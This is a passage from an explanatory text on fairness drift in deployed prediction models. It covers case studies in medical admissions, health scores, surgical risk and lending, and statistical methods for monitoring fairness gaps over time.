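Mathematical models can show how a fairness gap might change after deployment, but finding out what happened in a particular organisation requires its records. Few organisations have kept enough records or let outsiders see them. In two well-documented cases, at a London medical school and a US hospital, investigators established that a program had inherited a bias from earlier practice, but neither case includes a year-by-year record of the bias. Most studies that track gaps over time have run models on archived data.

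### An admissions program that copied its selectors

In the 1970s Geoffrey Franglen, vice-dean of St George's Hospital Medical School, studied how he and his colleagues screened written applications, then wrote a program to imitate them. The screening mattered because about three-quarters of applicants failed at this stage, while about 70% of those interviewed got an offer, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*. In 1979 the school had both the program and the selectors assess each applicant, and their assessments agreed 90–95% of the time. By 1982 the program did all the initial screening. Franglen had kept adjusting its rules until the scores matched the selectors' grades, which is roughly what training does. He wrote the rules by hand, though, so the program was not machine learning in the modern sense.

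The program also reproduced the selectors' treatment of women and ethnic minorities. The application form did not ask about race, so the program inferred it from surname and place of birth. The Commission for Racial Equality, a public body that investigated discrimination, found that a non-European name could take 15 points off an applicant's score and that women lost three points on average. As many as 60 applicants a year may have missed an interview because of their race or sex, according to the AI Incident Database's copy of *A Blot on the Profession*, a 1988 editorial from the *British Medical Journal*.

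William Evans, a junior administrator, raised the problem internally in 1984, and his manager told him to keep it confidential. Two years later Joe Collier, a senior lecturer, came across Evans using the program. In *A racist episode a necessary reminder*, Collier (2020) recalls asking him to enter the same applicant in two ways. The applicant scored 19 as a white man and would get an interview, but scored 37 as a non-white woman and would not. The 18-point difference equals the sum of the two penalties the Commission found. IEEE Spectrum describes those penalties as points taken off, but in Collier's account a higher score was worse.

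Collier and his colleague Aggrey Burke, a psychiatrist, reported the school to the Commission, which published its findings in February 1988. The school accepted the allegations as proven and revised its procedures, according to Hansard's *St George's Medical School* (1988), part of the official record of the British Parliament.

The program itself was the decisive record because Evans could rerun an application in a few seconds with only the race and sex changed. A human selector asked to rejudge an application that way could not be expected to give an uninfluenced answer.

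Admissions statistics would have led investigators to suspect other medical schools before St George's. Burke and Collier had already compared 11 London medical schools by classifying the surnames of students who took their final exams between 1982 and 1984. Gulliver (2019), in *Psychiatrist who started a quiet revolution in medicine*, reports that 12% of the students at St George's had non-European names, second only to the Royal Free at 14%. Those students had also begun their courses before the program did all the screening. Nobody knew the ethnic mix of the applicants, so a school's share of minority students was weak evidence of how fairly it selected them. The Commission therefore recommended adding a question about race to the application form.

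The agreement rate cannot establish the editorial's conclusion that the program "was not introducing new bias". With about 2,000 applicants a year, disagreement on 5–10% of them means 100 to 200 people, more than the 60 who may have lost an interview through discrimination. If the disagreements fell mostly on women and minorities, the program could have added bias and still matched the selectors' decisions 90% of the time. To check, the school would have needed the results of the 1979 comparison broken down by group.

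### A health score trained on past spending

In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a commercial score that inherited a bias from spending records, rather than from people's decisions as the medical school's program had. US hospitals used the score to choose patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, scores of this type covered about 200 million people a year. At the hospital in the study, patients who scored above the 97th percentile qualified automatically, and doctors considered those above the 55th.

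The developer left race out of the inputs and trained the model to predict each patient's medical costs in the following year. Sicker patients tend to cost more, but among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients. A model that predicted costs accurately would therefore underestimate how ill Black patients were. At the 97th percentile of predicted cost, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8.

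The score was well calibrated for cost but badly calibrated for health, so it would have passed an audit that checked it only against costs. At the median score, Black patients went on to incur $5,147 in costs and White patients $4,995.

Obermeyer and colleagues could see this because they had the model's inputs, its scores, the label it was trained to predict, and later outcomes for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. The outcomes included diagnoses, blood pressure readings and laboratory tests as well as insurance claims. Researchers outside a company can usually document a disparity, but without the label and the outcomes they have to guess at its cause.

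To test the cause, Obermeyer and colleagues trained new models on the hospital's own records, changing only the label. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-scoring 3% when the label was total cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. This is strong evidence that the choice of label produced much of the disparity, but it does not explain why spending on Black patients was lower. All the patients had insurance, and the researchers suggest other possible reasons, including transport, work and childcare, mistrust of the health system, and doctors' treatment of Black patients.

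They also simulated a score with no racial gap in health by replacing healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it until the two were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients who qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%. The swaps used patients' actual numbers of conditions, which are not available when a model makes its prediction, so the 26.7% from the retrained model is a better guide to what a new label could achieve, although the 46.5% is often taken as the size of the correction.

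Doctors made the final decisions for most patients, so they could in principle have corrected the score. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have produced 18.3%, and choosing those with the most predicted illness would have produced 26.9%. Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that doctors corrected a small part of the bias, but the difference between 19.2% and the random result was not statistically significant in their test (p = 0.83).

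### Ten years of surgical predictions

The score's records covered 2013 to 2015, and Obermeyer and colleagues did not examine whether the gap was growing. *Fairness drift* is a change in a fairness gap after a model is built. The most detailed evidence on it comes from *Emerging algorithmic bias* (Davis, Dorn and colleagues, 2025), which used records of 1,739,666 surgical cases at US Department of Veterans Affairs facilities.

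Davis and colleagues built three models to predict whether a patient would die, return to hospital unexpectedly or develop pneumonia within 30 days of surgery. The models imitated a calculator from the American College of Surgeons that doctors and patients have used for over a decade. Each was a *random forest*, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. None used race as an input. They trained the models on cases from 2013, set aside a fifth of that year's cases to measure the starting gaps, and then evaluated the models every quarter from 2014 to 2023.

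Each model ran in two versions, one of which never changed. For the other, a monitoring program tracked the calibration of predictions across all patients and, when it worsened, determined whether and how to recalibrate the model. The program recalibrated the mortality model twice, the pneumonia model four times and the readmission model six times.

Recalibration keeps the trained model and corrects its output. The simplest version adds the same constant to everyone:

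log(new odds) = log(old odds) + c

Suppose readmissions have become rarer and c is −0.3. A patient's predicted risk then falls from 11% to 8.4%, below the study's cut-off of 8.8%, so the model no longer flags that patient. It raises fewer false alarms but misses more readmissions. This happened to the readmission model. Recalibration restored its accuracy and calibration, but its true positive rate fell below the starting level.

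The correction depends on a patient's score, not the patient's group. If predictions have worsened for only one group, a correction fitted to all patients also changes predictions for the groups that did not need it.

The next table shows how the gap in accuracy (the share of patients the model classified correctly) changed. A positive starting gap means the model was initially more accurate for Black patients than for White patients, or for women than for men.

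| Outcome | Groups | Gap in 2013 (points) | Without updates | With recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | Black and White | +1.3 | Widened | Still widened |
| Readmission | Black and White | −0.5 | Stable | Stable |
| Pneumonia | Women and men | +9.0 | Widened | Still widened |
| Readmission | Women and men | +9.6 | Widened | Stayed near its starting level |
| Mortality | Women and men | +12.5 | Widened | Widened less |

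The pneumonia model's accuracy fell for both Black and White patients, but faster for Black patients. The model had started out slightly more accurate for Black patients, so an audit in 2013 would have found no disadvantage to them on this measure. The faster decline presumably erased that lead and then opened a gap in the other direction. Recalibration improved accuracy for both groups but did not close the gap.

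The readmission model shows that overall performance is a poor guide to fairness drift. Its overall performance declined the most of the three, but its racial gaps stayed stable because it deteriorated for both groups together.

### Why the measures disagreed

The gaps between women and men are harder to interpret. Only 2.3% of the patients in 2013 developed pneumonia, so accuracy mostly reflects how the model treated the other 97.7%:

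accuracy = 0.023 × (true positive rate) + 0.977 × (share of patients without pneumonia whom the model did not flag)

Falling accuracy therefore mainly means more false alarms. Women had fewer complications than men, and a single cut-off tends to produce fewer false alarms in a lower-risk group but also to miss more of its cases. In 2013 the pneumonia model was 9 points more accurate for women, but its true positive rate was 18 points lower for them (95% confidence interval 1 to 34 points). The widening accuracy gap was therefore not obviously a growing disadvantage to women, and accuracy was nearly irrelevant for women who went on to develop pneumonia.

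In the pneumonia model without updates, the calibration gap between men and women narrowed while the accuracy gap widened. Davis and colleagues measured calibration with an index of the typical distance between predicted and observed risk. This distance stayed about the same for women and grew for men, whose predictions had started out better calibrated. A hospital that tracked only the calibration gap would have recorded an improvement in fairness, although predictions for women had not become more reliable overall.

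Recalibration then helped men more than women, which brought the calibration gap back. Davis and colleagues think this is probably because men made up about 91% of cases and so had the most influence on a correction fitted to everyone. The wider gap was arguably a better outcome than the narrower one, since men's predictions improved. If the hospital had aimed only to minimise the gap, it would have rejected the update.

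The paper is inconsistent about whether updating the pneumonia model reduced its accuracy gap between women and men. The discussion describes some improvement, but the statistical test found no significant difference between the two versions (p = 0.73 to 0.75), and the test seems more reliable.

### What the surgical study can establish

The three models never guided care, because Davis and colleagues ran them on past records. The models therefore could not have changed the outcomes used to judge them, as Mishler and Dalmasso showed can happen when doctors treat the patients a model flags. This makes the drift easier to interpret, since the models never changed and the drift must have come from changes in the patients, their care or the records. The pandemic likely contributed, because the rates of all three outcomes were unusual in 2020. But the study cannot show whether a calculator in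 daily use would drift by the same amount or in the same direction.

The updates were also only recalibrations. The study does not test whether training a new random forest on recent cases would have closed or widened the pneumonia model's racial gap.

Several groups were too small to analyse. The cohort for 2014 to 2023 included 11,396 operations on Native American and Alaska Native patients, or about 290 a quarter. If these patients developed pneumonia at the average rate, each quarter had about seven cases, and one more missed case would lower the true positive rate by 14 points. Davis and colleagues therefore compared only Black with White patients and women with men. They call the study exploratory. They tested many trends without correcting for the number of tests, although they used a stricter significance threshold than usual.

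### Moving a model to a new place

The patient population a model serves can change suddenly when a hospital buys it, because the developer trained it on patients from elsewhere. Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, trained a model to recognise skin conditions on 12,024 cases from a remote dermatology service with 17 sites in two US states. They counted an answer as correct if the right condition was among the model's top three. The largest accuracy gap between age groups was 1.05 points on other patients from the same service and 12.86 points on 1,843 cases from Colombia.

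A fixed model's gap in error rates will be the same in two places if the inputs, here mainly photographs, are distributed in the same way in both for patients of the same group with the same true diagnosis. The model will then make the same errors equally often in both places. The same reasoning applies to one hospital in two different years.

Schrouff and colleagues checked for differences in one part of the data at a time. The Colombian patients were older, with a median age of 44 against 40 in the United States. After the researchers reweighted the cases to match age and sex, three of the 27 categories of condition still differed in frequency. When they matched the diagnoses as well, the pictures still differed. For example, older women with one common type of growth had a median of five photographs in Colombia and three in the United States. Because demographics, diagnoses and pictures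 all differed, a method that corrects for only one kind of change would probably not have been enough. The tests identify what changed but do not measure how much each change contributed to the gap.

A second experiment compared units within the same hospital. Schrouff and colleagues took the records of 17,641 patients in general intensive care units in Boston and trained a model on 80% of them to predict stays of more than three days. They then tested it on general-unit patients not used in training and on patients in the hospital's cardiac units. The accuracy gap between women and men rose from 1 point in the general units to 2.7 in the cardiac units. The largest gap between age groups stayed at about 7 points, but the groups with high and low accuracy changed. Patients aged 45 to 64 were among those the model served badly in the general units but among those it served well in the cardiac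 units. A monitor that recorded only the size of the largest age gap would not have shown this change.

### Retraining every year

The invented lender retrains its model each January, which neither of these studies did. Schenk and Kern (2024) come closer in *Connecting Algorithmic Fairness to Quality Dimensions in Machine Learning in Official Statistics*. They used German labour-market records from 2010 to 2016 to predict whether newly unemployed people would stay unemployed for more than a year. They trained a new random forest on each year's records, with the same inputs and settings, and tested it on the next year's.

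Overall performance hardly changed from year to year, but the difference in false negative rates between non-German and German job seekers grew considerably. A false negative here is a person wrongly predicted to find work within a year, who might therefore miss early support if an agency relied on the prediction. The models also came to exaggerate the real difference between the two groups' rates of long-term unemployment.

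Retraining on fresh data therefore does not necessarily prevent fairness drift. But the data allow at most six pairs of years, and both the model and the test cases changed each time. The increase could have come from what the newer models learned, changes among the job seekers, or both. As with the surgical models, nobody acted on the predictions, so the study provides no evidence about feedback.

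### The shortage of evidence from live systems

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeatedly measured the fairness gap of a live system using the predictions that people acted on. This may be partly because organisations often do not monitor deployed models closely. Stanford HAI's policy brief *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (2026) reports that most AI tools deployed in radiology lack robust performance monitoring, although radiology has more AI tools approved by the US regulator than any other field of healthcare.

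The closest example is older and does not break its results down by group. In *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*, Davis, Walsh and Matheny (2022) evaluated the stored predictions of two models in use at Vanderbilt University Medical Center, month by month. One model estimated the risk of suicidal thoughts or a suicide attempt within 30 days. In its first year, staff had to screen a median of 19 flagged patients to find one at risk. The number jumped in February 2021, and the median from then on was 136.

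The hospital had begun applying the model to a much broader range of patients. The model itself had not deteriorated, since the number was still 22 among the original kinds of patients. The researchers could tell the difference because they knew when the hospital had changed how it used the model. Someone with only the predictions and outcomes would have seen what looked like a sudden failure.

The other Vanderbilt model predicted readmissions. In the last year of its evaluation, actual readmissions may have begun to fall relative to predictions. That could mean that the model was becoming less accurate or that the hospital was getting better at preventing readmissions, and the two explanations would require opposite responses.

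### Inherited bias and bias that arose later

The medical school's program and the health score had inherited their biases before anyone used them. The pneumonia model's racial accuracy gap is different, because the model did not disadvantage Black patients on that measure in 2013. Nine points of its accuracy gap between women and men were present at the start, and the rest developed later. Even those 9 points may not be inherited bias, since a difference in complication rates alone can produce such a gap.

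A fairness gap that appears late can still have an early cause. The lender inherited a bias against one district from its base model, but the gap appeared only after the lender opened a branch there and people from the district began to apply. Something similar may have happened with the skin model. Its training patients were relatively young, so it may always have been worse at recognising conditions in older patients like those the Colombian service saw.

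Annual retraining further complicates the distinction between inherited and recent bias, because each new model can inherit a bias that its predecessor did not have. If German employers became less willing to hire foreigners in 2014, a model trained on that year's records would learn the effects of that change, and the resulting bias would be both inherited and recent.

The lender could partly separate these effects by running old and new models on old and new applications. Suppose the selection-rate gaps were as follows:

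| | 2024 applications | 2026 applications |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 model | 6 points | 10 points |
| 2026 model | 7 points | 13 points |

Between 2024 and 2026, the gap that applicants actually experienced rose from 6 to 13 points. If the lender substitutes the new applications first and then the retrained model, the applications account for 4 points of the increase and retraining for 3. In the reverse order, retraining accounts for 1 point and the applications for 6. The split depends on the order because retraining widens the gap more among the new applicants than among the old ones, so part of the increase comes from the two changes together.

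The table cannot show whether the original 6 points came from the officers, the base model or the fitting. They were already there when the lender deployed the model, so following the model for another ten years would not show their source either. The lender needs evidence from before deployment, such as a set of applications that both the officers and the model had scored, with the results kept separately for each group.

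## Measuring fairness while a system runs

The comparison of the lender's 2024 and 2026 models treated each gap as an exact number. A real lender would have to estimate those gaps from a limited number of decisions. It would not know how some of those decisions turned out, it might not know the applicants' race, and it would replace the model every January. Statistical methods can handle some of these difficulties, but they cannot recover data that the lender never collected. A *fairness monitor* is a program that estimates a fairness gap and the uncertainty of that estimate as a system makes decisions.

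### Outcomes that arrive late or never

The lender can calculate its selection rates at the end of each day, but it can't calculate true positive rates until it knows who repaid. If its loans last 12 months, full results for the January model start to arrive the following January, when the lender replaces that model.

Counting loan outcomes as they come in gives misleading figures. A borrower can default in the third month, but hardly anyone finishes repaying a 12-month loan by then, so nearly all the early outcomes are defaults. If one group's defaults tend to come sooner, the early figures will also show a gap between groups that may later disappear. The monitor has to wait until every loan in a batch has ended.

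A lender never learns whether the applicants it declined would have repaid, a problem researchers call *selective labels*. In the earlier example of 200 applications, the lender approved 60 people in group A and 45 in group B who would repay, and it declined 36 people in group A and 50 in group B. If none of the declined applicants would have repaid, the true positive rate is 100% in both groups. If all of them would have, it is 63% in group A and 47% in group B. Without more information, the gap could be anywhere from 53 points in favour of group A to 38 points in favour of group B, and a longer wait or a larger sample would not narrow that range much.

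Research on monitoring often assumes that this problem doesn't arise. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025) note in *Algorithmic Fairness* that in the classic version of the lending example, the bank learns whether each customer would repay, even if it refuses the loan.

The lender could get the missing outcomes by lending to some declined applicants at random. Suppose it declines 500 of 1,000 applicants in group B, then lends to 50 of the 500, chosen by lottery. If five repay, the best estimate is that 50 of the 500 would have. The 95% range is about 17 to 109, so if 450 of the approved applicants repay, the true positive rate is between 80% and 96%. That is far better than no estimate, but 45 of the 50 borrowers default, which hurts them as well as the lender.

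*Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) presents methods for checking fairness that allow the chance of entering the sample to differ between groups and change over time. A lender using them would have to record each applicant's chance of getting a loan as well as the decision.

Another option is to monitor a measure that does not depend on outcomes. *FairCanary* (Ghosh, Shanbhag and Wilson, 2022) compares the scores that a model gives to two groups. It sorts each group's scores, divides them into equal shares, and subtracts one group's average in each share from the other group's average in the matching share. With ten shares, for example, it compares the top tenth of group A with the top tenth of group B.

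Comparing scores between groups can reveal differences that a selection rate misses. In one illustration, two groups both have positive rates of about 95% at one cut-off, but 60% and 90% at a slightly lower one. However, a difference in scores may reflect a real difference in risk, and monitoring cannot establish whether it does without data on outcomes.

| Measure | What the lender needs | When it can have it |
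|---|---|---|
| Selection-rate gap | Decisions and groups | The same day |
| Gap in scores | Scores and groups | The same day |
| Calibration gap among approved applicants | Repayment records and groups | After the loans have run their course |
| True-positive-rate gap | The same, plus an estimate for declined applicants | After the loans have run their course, and only with an experiment or an assumption |

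### Group membership that is missing or guessed

Every row of the table requires knowing who belongs to which group. *An Operational Perspective to Fairness Interventions* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) explains that this information is often unavailable or costly to collect, and that organisations that have it often restrict access even for their own staff. The paper treats availability as a scale, from no group data, through a small validation sample, to group data for every live decision. A lender that knows the race only of applicants who volunteer it could still monitor those applications, but it would have fewer cases, and those applicants may differ from the rest.

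Many organisations guess instead, as researchers did from borrowers' names in the study of the US lending platform. If the mistakes have nothing to do with the decisions, guessing makes a selection-rate gap look smaller:

measured gap = true gap × (share of guessed A who are A + share of guessed B who are B − 1)

Suppose the lender is right about 90% of the people it assigns to group A and 70% of those it assigns to group B. It would then measure the true gap of 14 points as 14 × 0.6 = 8.4 points.

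Mistakes in guessing group may well be related to the decisions, though, especially if the model and the guess use the same information. Suppose 60 of group B's 100 applicants live in a district that the model penalises, and nobody in group A does. The model approves 40% of those 60 and 65% of the other 40, so group B's selection rate is 50%. A monitor that guesses group from district assigns the 60 to group B and the other 40 to group A. It measures selection rates of 40% for group B and 64% for group A, a gap of 24 points.

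When a lender guesses applicants' groups, its estimate of the gap between groups can be too small or too large, and more data will only narrow the interval around the wrong number. To find out which, the lender needs a sample of people who have stated their group, and it has to compare the errors in its guesses separately for approved and declined applicants.

### How many cases a small group needs

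Even perfect records may contain too few people from a small group. Suppose a chain of hospitals scores 1,000 patients a day for the risk of a complication that a tenth of them develop. The model flags about 80% of those who develop it. One patient in ten belongs to group B, and the hospitals want to detect a five-point gap in the true positive rate. They accept a 5% risk of a false finding and want an 80% chance of detecting a real gap. The standard approximation is:

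positive cases needed in the small group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × p(1 − p) × (1 + 1/k) ÷ gap²

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the 5% and 80% requirements, p is the true positive rate, and k is how many times larger the other group is. With p = 0.8, k = 9 and a gap of 0.05, group B needs about 560 patients who develop the complication. Only a tenth of patients develop it, so the hospitals have to score 5,600 patients from group B, or 56,000 across both groups. Scoring that many takes eight weeks, plus another month if the hospitals wait 30 days for each outcome.

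Detecting a ten-point gap requires a quarter as many cases as detecting a five-point gap, and collecting them takes two weeks. If group B were one patient in a hundred, detecting a five-point gap would take about 17 months. At the rate estimated for the surgical study, collecting 560 pneumonia cases among Native American and Alaska Native patients would take 20 years.

Lenders are in a different position because most applicants would repay. If 80% of group B would repay, a lender needs only 700 applicants from that group to get 560 positive cases. At 1,000 applications a day, it could receive those 700 in a week, but it would then have to wait a year for the outcomes.

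A monitor that finds no significant gap in a small group may lack the data to detect one. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, show this with synthetic patient records for 16 diseases. The largest gap in error rates between age groups averaged 11 points and was not statistically significant for any disease. But the smallest group had so few positive cases that the test could reliably detect only gaps of 33 points or more. Roy and colleagues recommend reporting the smallest detectable gap next to every result, which would at least stop readers from assuming that a system is fair because the test found no significant gap.

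Very small groups can also produce large gaps by chance. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, used records from COMPAS, a US tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. The test data included seven Asian defendants and one Native American. One model's largest gap in error rates was 100 percentage points, but it fell to 30 points when Narla left out groups of fewer than 30 people. Leaving out small groups makes the figure more reliable but removes those defendants from the audit, so the audit report should say that nobody knows how the model treats them.

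### From running counts to an interval

For a selection-rate gap, a monitor needs only four counts: the applicants and the approvals in each group. After each decision it updates the counts, divides approvals by applicants, and subtracts one rate from the other. It then adds a margin of error. A common choice is the Hoeffding bound, which for one group is:

margin = √(ln(2/δ) ÷ 2n)

Here n is the number of decisions and δ is the acceptable chance that the interval misses the true rate. For 95% confidence in the gap between two groups' rates, δ can be 0.025 for each group. With 1,000 decisions in each group, the margin is 0.047 for each rate and about 0.09 for the gap.

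If the lender's rates were still 64% and 50%, the monitor would estimate the gap at between 5 and 23 points. With the original 100 applicants in each group, the margin would have been 30 points, so the 14-point gap could have been due to chance. Halving the margin takes four times as many decisions.

The Hoeffding bound is conservative because it must hold for any approval rate and any sample size. The usual large-sample approximation would give a margin of about 0.04 for 1,000 decisions in each group. That would be accurate enough for a single check at most lenders.

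*Monitoring of Static Fairness* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) extends this approach to more complicated measures and to sequences of events. It models the system as a *Markov chain*, in which the probability of the next event depends only on the current state, such as the applicant's group and credit score. The probabilities may be unknown but must not change. If every state is observable, the monitor pairs one outcome from each group, averages the differences, and applies a similar bound.

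Hidden states make measuring fairness much harder. Suppose the lender alternates between a strict and a lenient policy for months at a time. A simple monitor could process thousands of decisions made under the strict policy and produce a narrow interval around a rate that does not hold over the long run.

Henzinger and colleagues require an upper limit on the *mixing time*, roughly how many steps it takes for a system's starting state to stop affecting its behavior. For a simple rate, the margin of error is multiplied by three times the square root of that limit. If the limit is four steps, the margin is six times as wide, and the monitor needs 36 times as much data for the same precision. An outside auditor is unlikely to know the mixing time of a bank's lending policy.

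In tests on standard lending and college-admission examples, each update took less than a millisecond, so computing power is not much of an obstacle to fairness monitoring. It is harder to determine whether a real lender satisfies the assumptions.

### Why continuous checking needs a wider interval

A 95% interval has at most a 5% chance of missing the true gap if the lender looks at it once. If the lender checks 12 separate months of data, and each interval has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error is 46%. The chance of an error grows more slowly when the monitor adds new decisions to the same running counts, but it still grows. Cano and colleagues point out that such a monitor will almost certainly be wrong at some point if it runs forever. A lender that checked daily and acted on the first alarm would eventually report a gap even if the system were fair.

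Researchers call a monitor *pointwise sound* if each interval is reliable by itself, and *uniformly sound* if all its intervals are likely to be correct together. One way to get the stronger guarantee is to divide the 5% risk among all future checks. Henzinger and colleagues use this method for systems with hidden states:

risk allowed at check t = (6 ÷ π²) × 5% ÷ t²

The first check is allowed a risk of about 3%, the second 0.8% and the third 0.3%, and the endless series adds up to exactly 5%. Because later checks are allowed so little risk, their intervals must be wider. In the lender's case, the margin after 1,000 decisions in each group rises from 0.09 to about 0.19. Cano and colleagues' formula, designed for long runs, gives almost the same margin, 0.20. With either formula, the lender could not rule out chance as the cause of its 14-point gap until it had about 2,000 decisions in each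 group.

Checking less often allows a narrower margin. If the lender committed in advance to 12 monthly checks and divided the risk of a false alarm equally among them, the margin at 1,000 decisions per group would be about 0.12. That seems a sensible compromise for a lender that could not act on a daily alarm.

Chugg and colleagues use another approach, *testing by betting*. An auditor starts with an imaginary £1 and bets that the system favours group A. For each pair of decisions, one from each group, the auditor could stake 20% of the money:

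- If the lender approves only the applicant from group A, the money grows by 20%.
- If it approves only the applicant from group B, the money shrinks by 20%.
- If it treats both the same, the money does not change.

An auditor can test a running system by starting with £1 and betting on pairs of people, one from each group. The auditor wins money when only the first person is selected and loses money when only the second is. In a fair system, gains and losses are equally likely, so the auditor cannot expect to make money. The chance of ever reaching £20 is at most 5%, however often the auditor looks. With selection rates of 64% and 50%, the auditor would reach £20 after about 165 pairs on average.

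That is far fewer than the 2,000 decisions per group needed for the interval, partly because the bet shows only that the system favours group A, not by how much. The number is also low because the auditor in the example guessed the direction correctly and chose a nearly ideal stake. In practice, the auditor can adjust the stakes as results come in, as long as each stake depends only on earlier decisions.

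### A system that changes during the measurement

The hospitals could replace their model halfway through the eight weeks. If the gap was 2 points under the old model and 12 under the new one, the pooled figure would be about 7 points, which is wrong for both models. If the decision log records the model version, the hospitals can measure the gap for each model separately, but each half then has only 280 positive cases in group B, so the smallest gap they can reliably detect rises from 5 points to about 7.

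Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, study audits during which the owner may keep changing the model. They ask which updates leave the audited property unchanged, and how many labelled cases an auditor needs to estimate that property when the owner can choose among such updates. Their guarantee covers only updates that preserve the property, so an auditor needs to measure again after an update that widens the fairness gap.

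The lender can make part of that measurement before it deploys the new model. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) describes an auditor who queries a model about people from a fixed pool, one at a time, and stops once there is enough evidence for a decision. The lender could run each January's model on the same pool without waiting for new outcomes. But the result applies to the people in the pool, and the gap among current applicants may differ, as it did when the skin-condition model moved to Colombia.

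Sometimes the people change instead of the model. In *Runtime Monitoring of Dynamic Fairness Properties*, Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues (2023) monitor the gap between two groups' average credit scores while a bank's loans are changing those scores. An ordinary running average would mix old scores with new ones. Their monitor avoids this in three steps:

1. It subtracts from each score it observes the change in the group's average since monitoring began.
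2. It averages the results to estimate where the group started.
3. It adds back the total change so far to get the current average.

This method works only if the effect of every decision on the average is known. In the lending example, a repaid loan raises the borrower's score by one point, so it raises the average in a group of 10,000 people by 0.0001. A default lowers it by the same amount. Real scores also change because of other lenders, missed phone bills and much else that one bank cannot see. The method also assumes that borrowers repay or default immediately, which Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge is a simplification.

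In tests on simulated loans, the monitor's estimates matched the true gap, and each update took about three microseconds. The monitor also measured a smaller final gap in average scores when a bank only maximised profit than when it equalised true positive rates. Monitoring only the bank's decisions could have suggested the opposite.

No monitor can work without some assumption about how the system changes. Cano and colleagues prove this with a system that refuses everyone up to some unknown date and then approves everyone. Before that date, its record is identical to that of a system that will refuse everyone forever, so a monitor cannot infer its long-run approval rate from past decisions.

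### Monitoring streams of events

Real records usually arrive as separate events, such as a loan decision in March and a default in November, and a monitor has to match them. In *Stream-Based Monitoring of Algorithmic Fairness*, Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2025) do this with RTLola, a language for writing rules about timed streams of data. They replayed COMPAS records from Broward County, Florida, in the order the events happened. When a defendant gets a risk score, the monitor starts tracking that person, records any reoffending, and stops after 730 days. It then updates the true and false positive rates for the defendant's group and raises an alarm if the rates of two groups differ by more than 10 percentage points.

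The monitor could not assess fairness for the first two years, because COMPAS predicts reoffending within two years and its predictions could not be checked sooner. Once results began to arrive, the monitor detected a gap in false positive rates between Black and White defendants in less than a month. Baumeister and colleagues consider the wait relatively unimportant, since courts use such tools for a long time. But the risk scores in the data date from 2013 and 2014, so the county had already issued all of them before the first alarm.

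To prevent false alarms early on, the monitor starts with imaginary cases:

estimated rate = (observed positives + prior × weight) ÷ (observed cases + weight)

For COMPAS, the prior was 50% and the weight was 100, as if the monitor had already counted 100 people in each group, half of them with high scores. This steadies the first estimates but can hide a real gap in a small group. If each group has 30 cases and the observed rates are 50% and 20%, the estimates are 50% and 43%. The estimated gap is 7 points instead of 30, and the monitor raises no alarm.

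In a simulated hiring test with a smaller weight of 24, the monitor took about 85 time steps to distinguish a fair system from one that accepted 50% of men and 20% of women. The choice of weight greatly affected the results of another simulation, in which places at university seminars were allocated. With a 10-point limit and a weight of 80, random selection set off 187 times as many alarms as a method designed to equalise acceptance rates. With a weight of 30, it set off only about six times as many. Unlike the interval methods, this monitor has no guarantee about its error rate, so its users have to choose the settings by simulation.

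The same group has since made such monitors easier to write. *FairMon* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026), a tool published in September, adds commands for conditional probabilities to RTLola and plots the results live. With it, the rule for COMPAS true positive rates takes 13 lines instead of 30. The group also connected the tool to a public EU database in which very large online platforms must explain each moderation decision.

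FairMon tracked how often the Google Play Store automated moderation in different languages during December 2025. The automated share stayed above 90% for Italian and English. For German, it often fell below 80% on weekdays but came close to 100% at weekends. FairMon could track the share daily because the calculation did not require later outcomes. However, the data do not show which decisions were wrong, so FairMon could not determine whether German speakers were better or worse off.

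### Judging each window or adding up small excesses

A monitor that has to notice change usually divides the decisions into windows, such as one per week. Amazon's SageMaker Clarify, as Narla describes it, recalculates its bias measures for each window and sends an alert if the confidence interval falls outside an allowed range. A *cumulative-sum* monitor, or CUSUM, carries evidence from one window to the next:

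new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + current gap − normal gap − allowance)

The allowance keeps trivial differences from adding to the total. Suppose the normal gap is 4 points, the allowance is 0.5 and the alarm sounds when the total reaches 15. The table compares a lasting rise in the gap with a single bad week.

| Week | Gap, lasting rise | Total | Gap, one bad week | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
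| 1 | 7 | 2.5 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 16 | 11.5 |
| 3 | 8 | 7.5 | 4 | 11 |
| 4 | 7 | 10 | 3 | 9.5 |
| 5 | 9 | 14.5 | 5 | 10 |
| 6 | 7 | 17 (alarm) | 4 | 9.5 |

A rule that applied a 10-point limit to each week separately would miss the lasting rise and trigger an alarm for the bad week. A lender could reasonably use both methods, since accumulation is suited to detecting a slow drift in who applies and single windows are suited to detecting a sudden fault, such as a broken data feed.

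Roy and colleagues measured how often a CUSUM monitor makes mistakes. They simulated 48 hospital systems, covering 16 diseases in three artificial populations, with 40 windows of 1,200 patients each. The monitor tracked the gap in error rates between privately insured patients and those who were uninsured or on Medicaid, US public insurance for people with low incomes. From the 20th window, they made the model miss more and more cases in the second group. They set the alarm threshold at four, six or eight times the gap's normal variation.

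| Alarm setting | Changes detected | Average delay when detected | False alarms | Average time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 41 of 48 | 1.5 windows (1,800 patients) | 59 | 10 windows |
| 6 | 40 of 48 | 2.5 windows (3,000 patients) | 27 | 21 windows |
| 8 | 38 of 48 | 2.9 windows (3,400 patients) | 11 | 52 windows |

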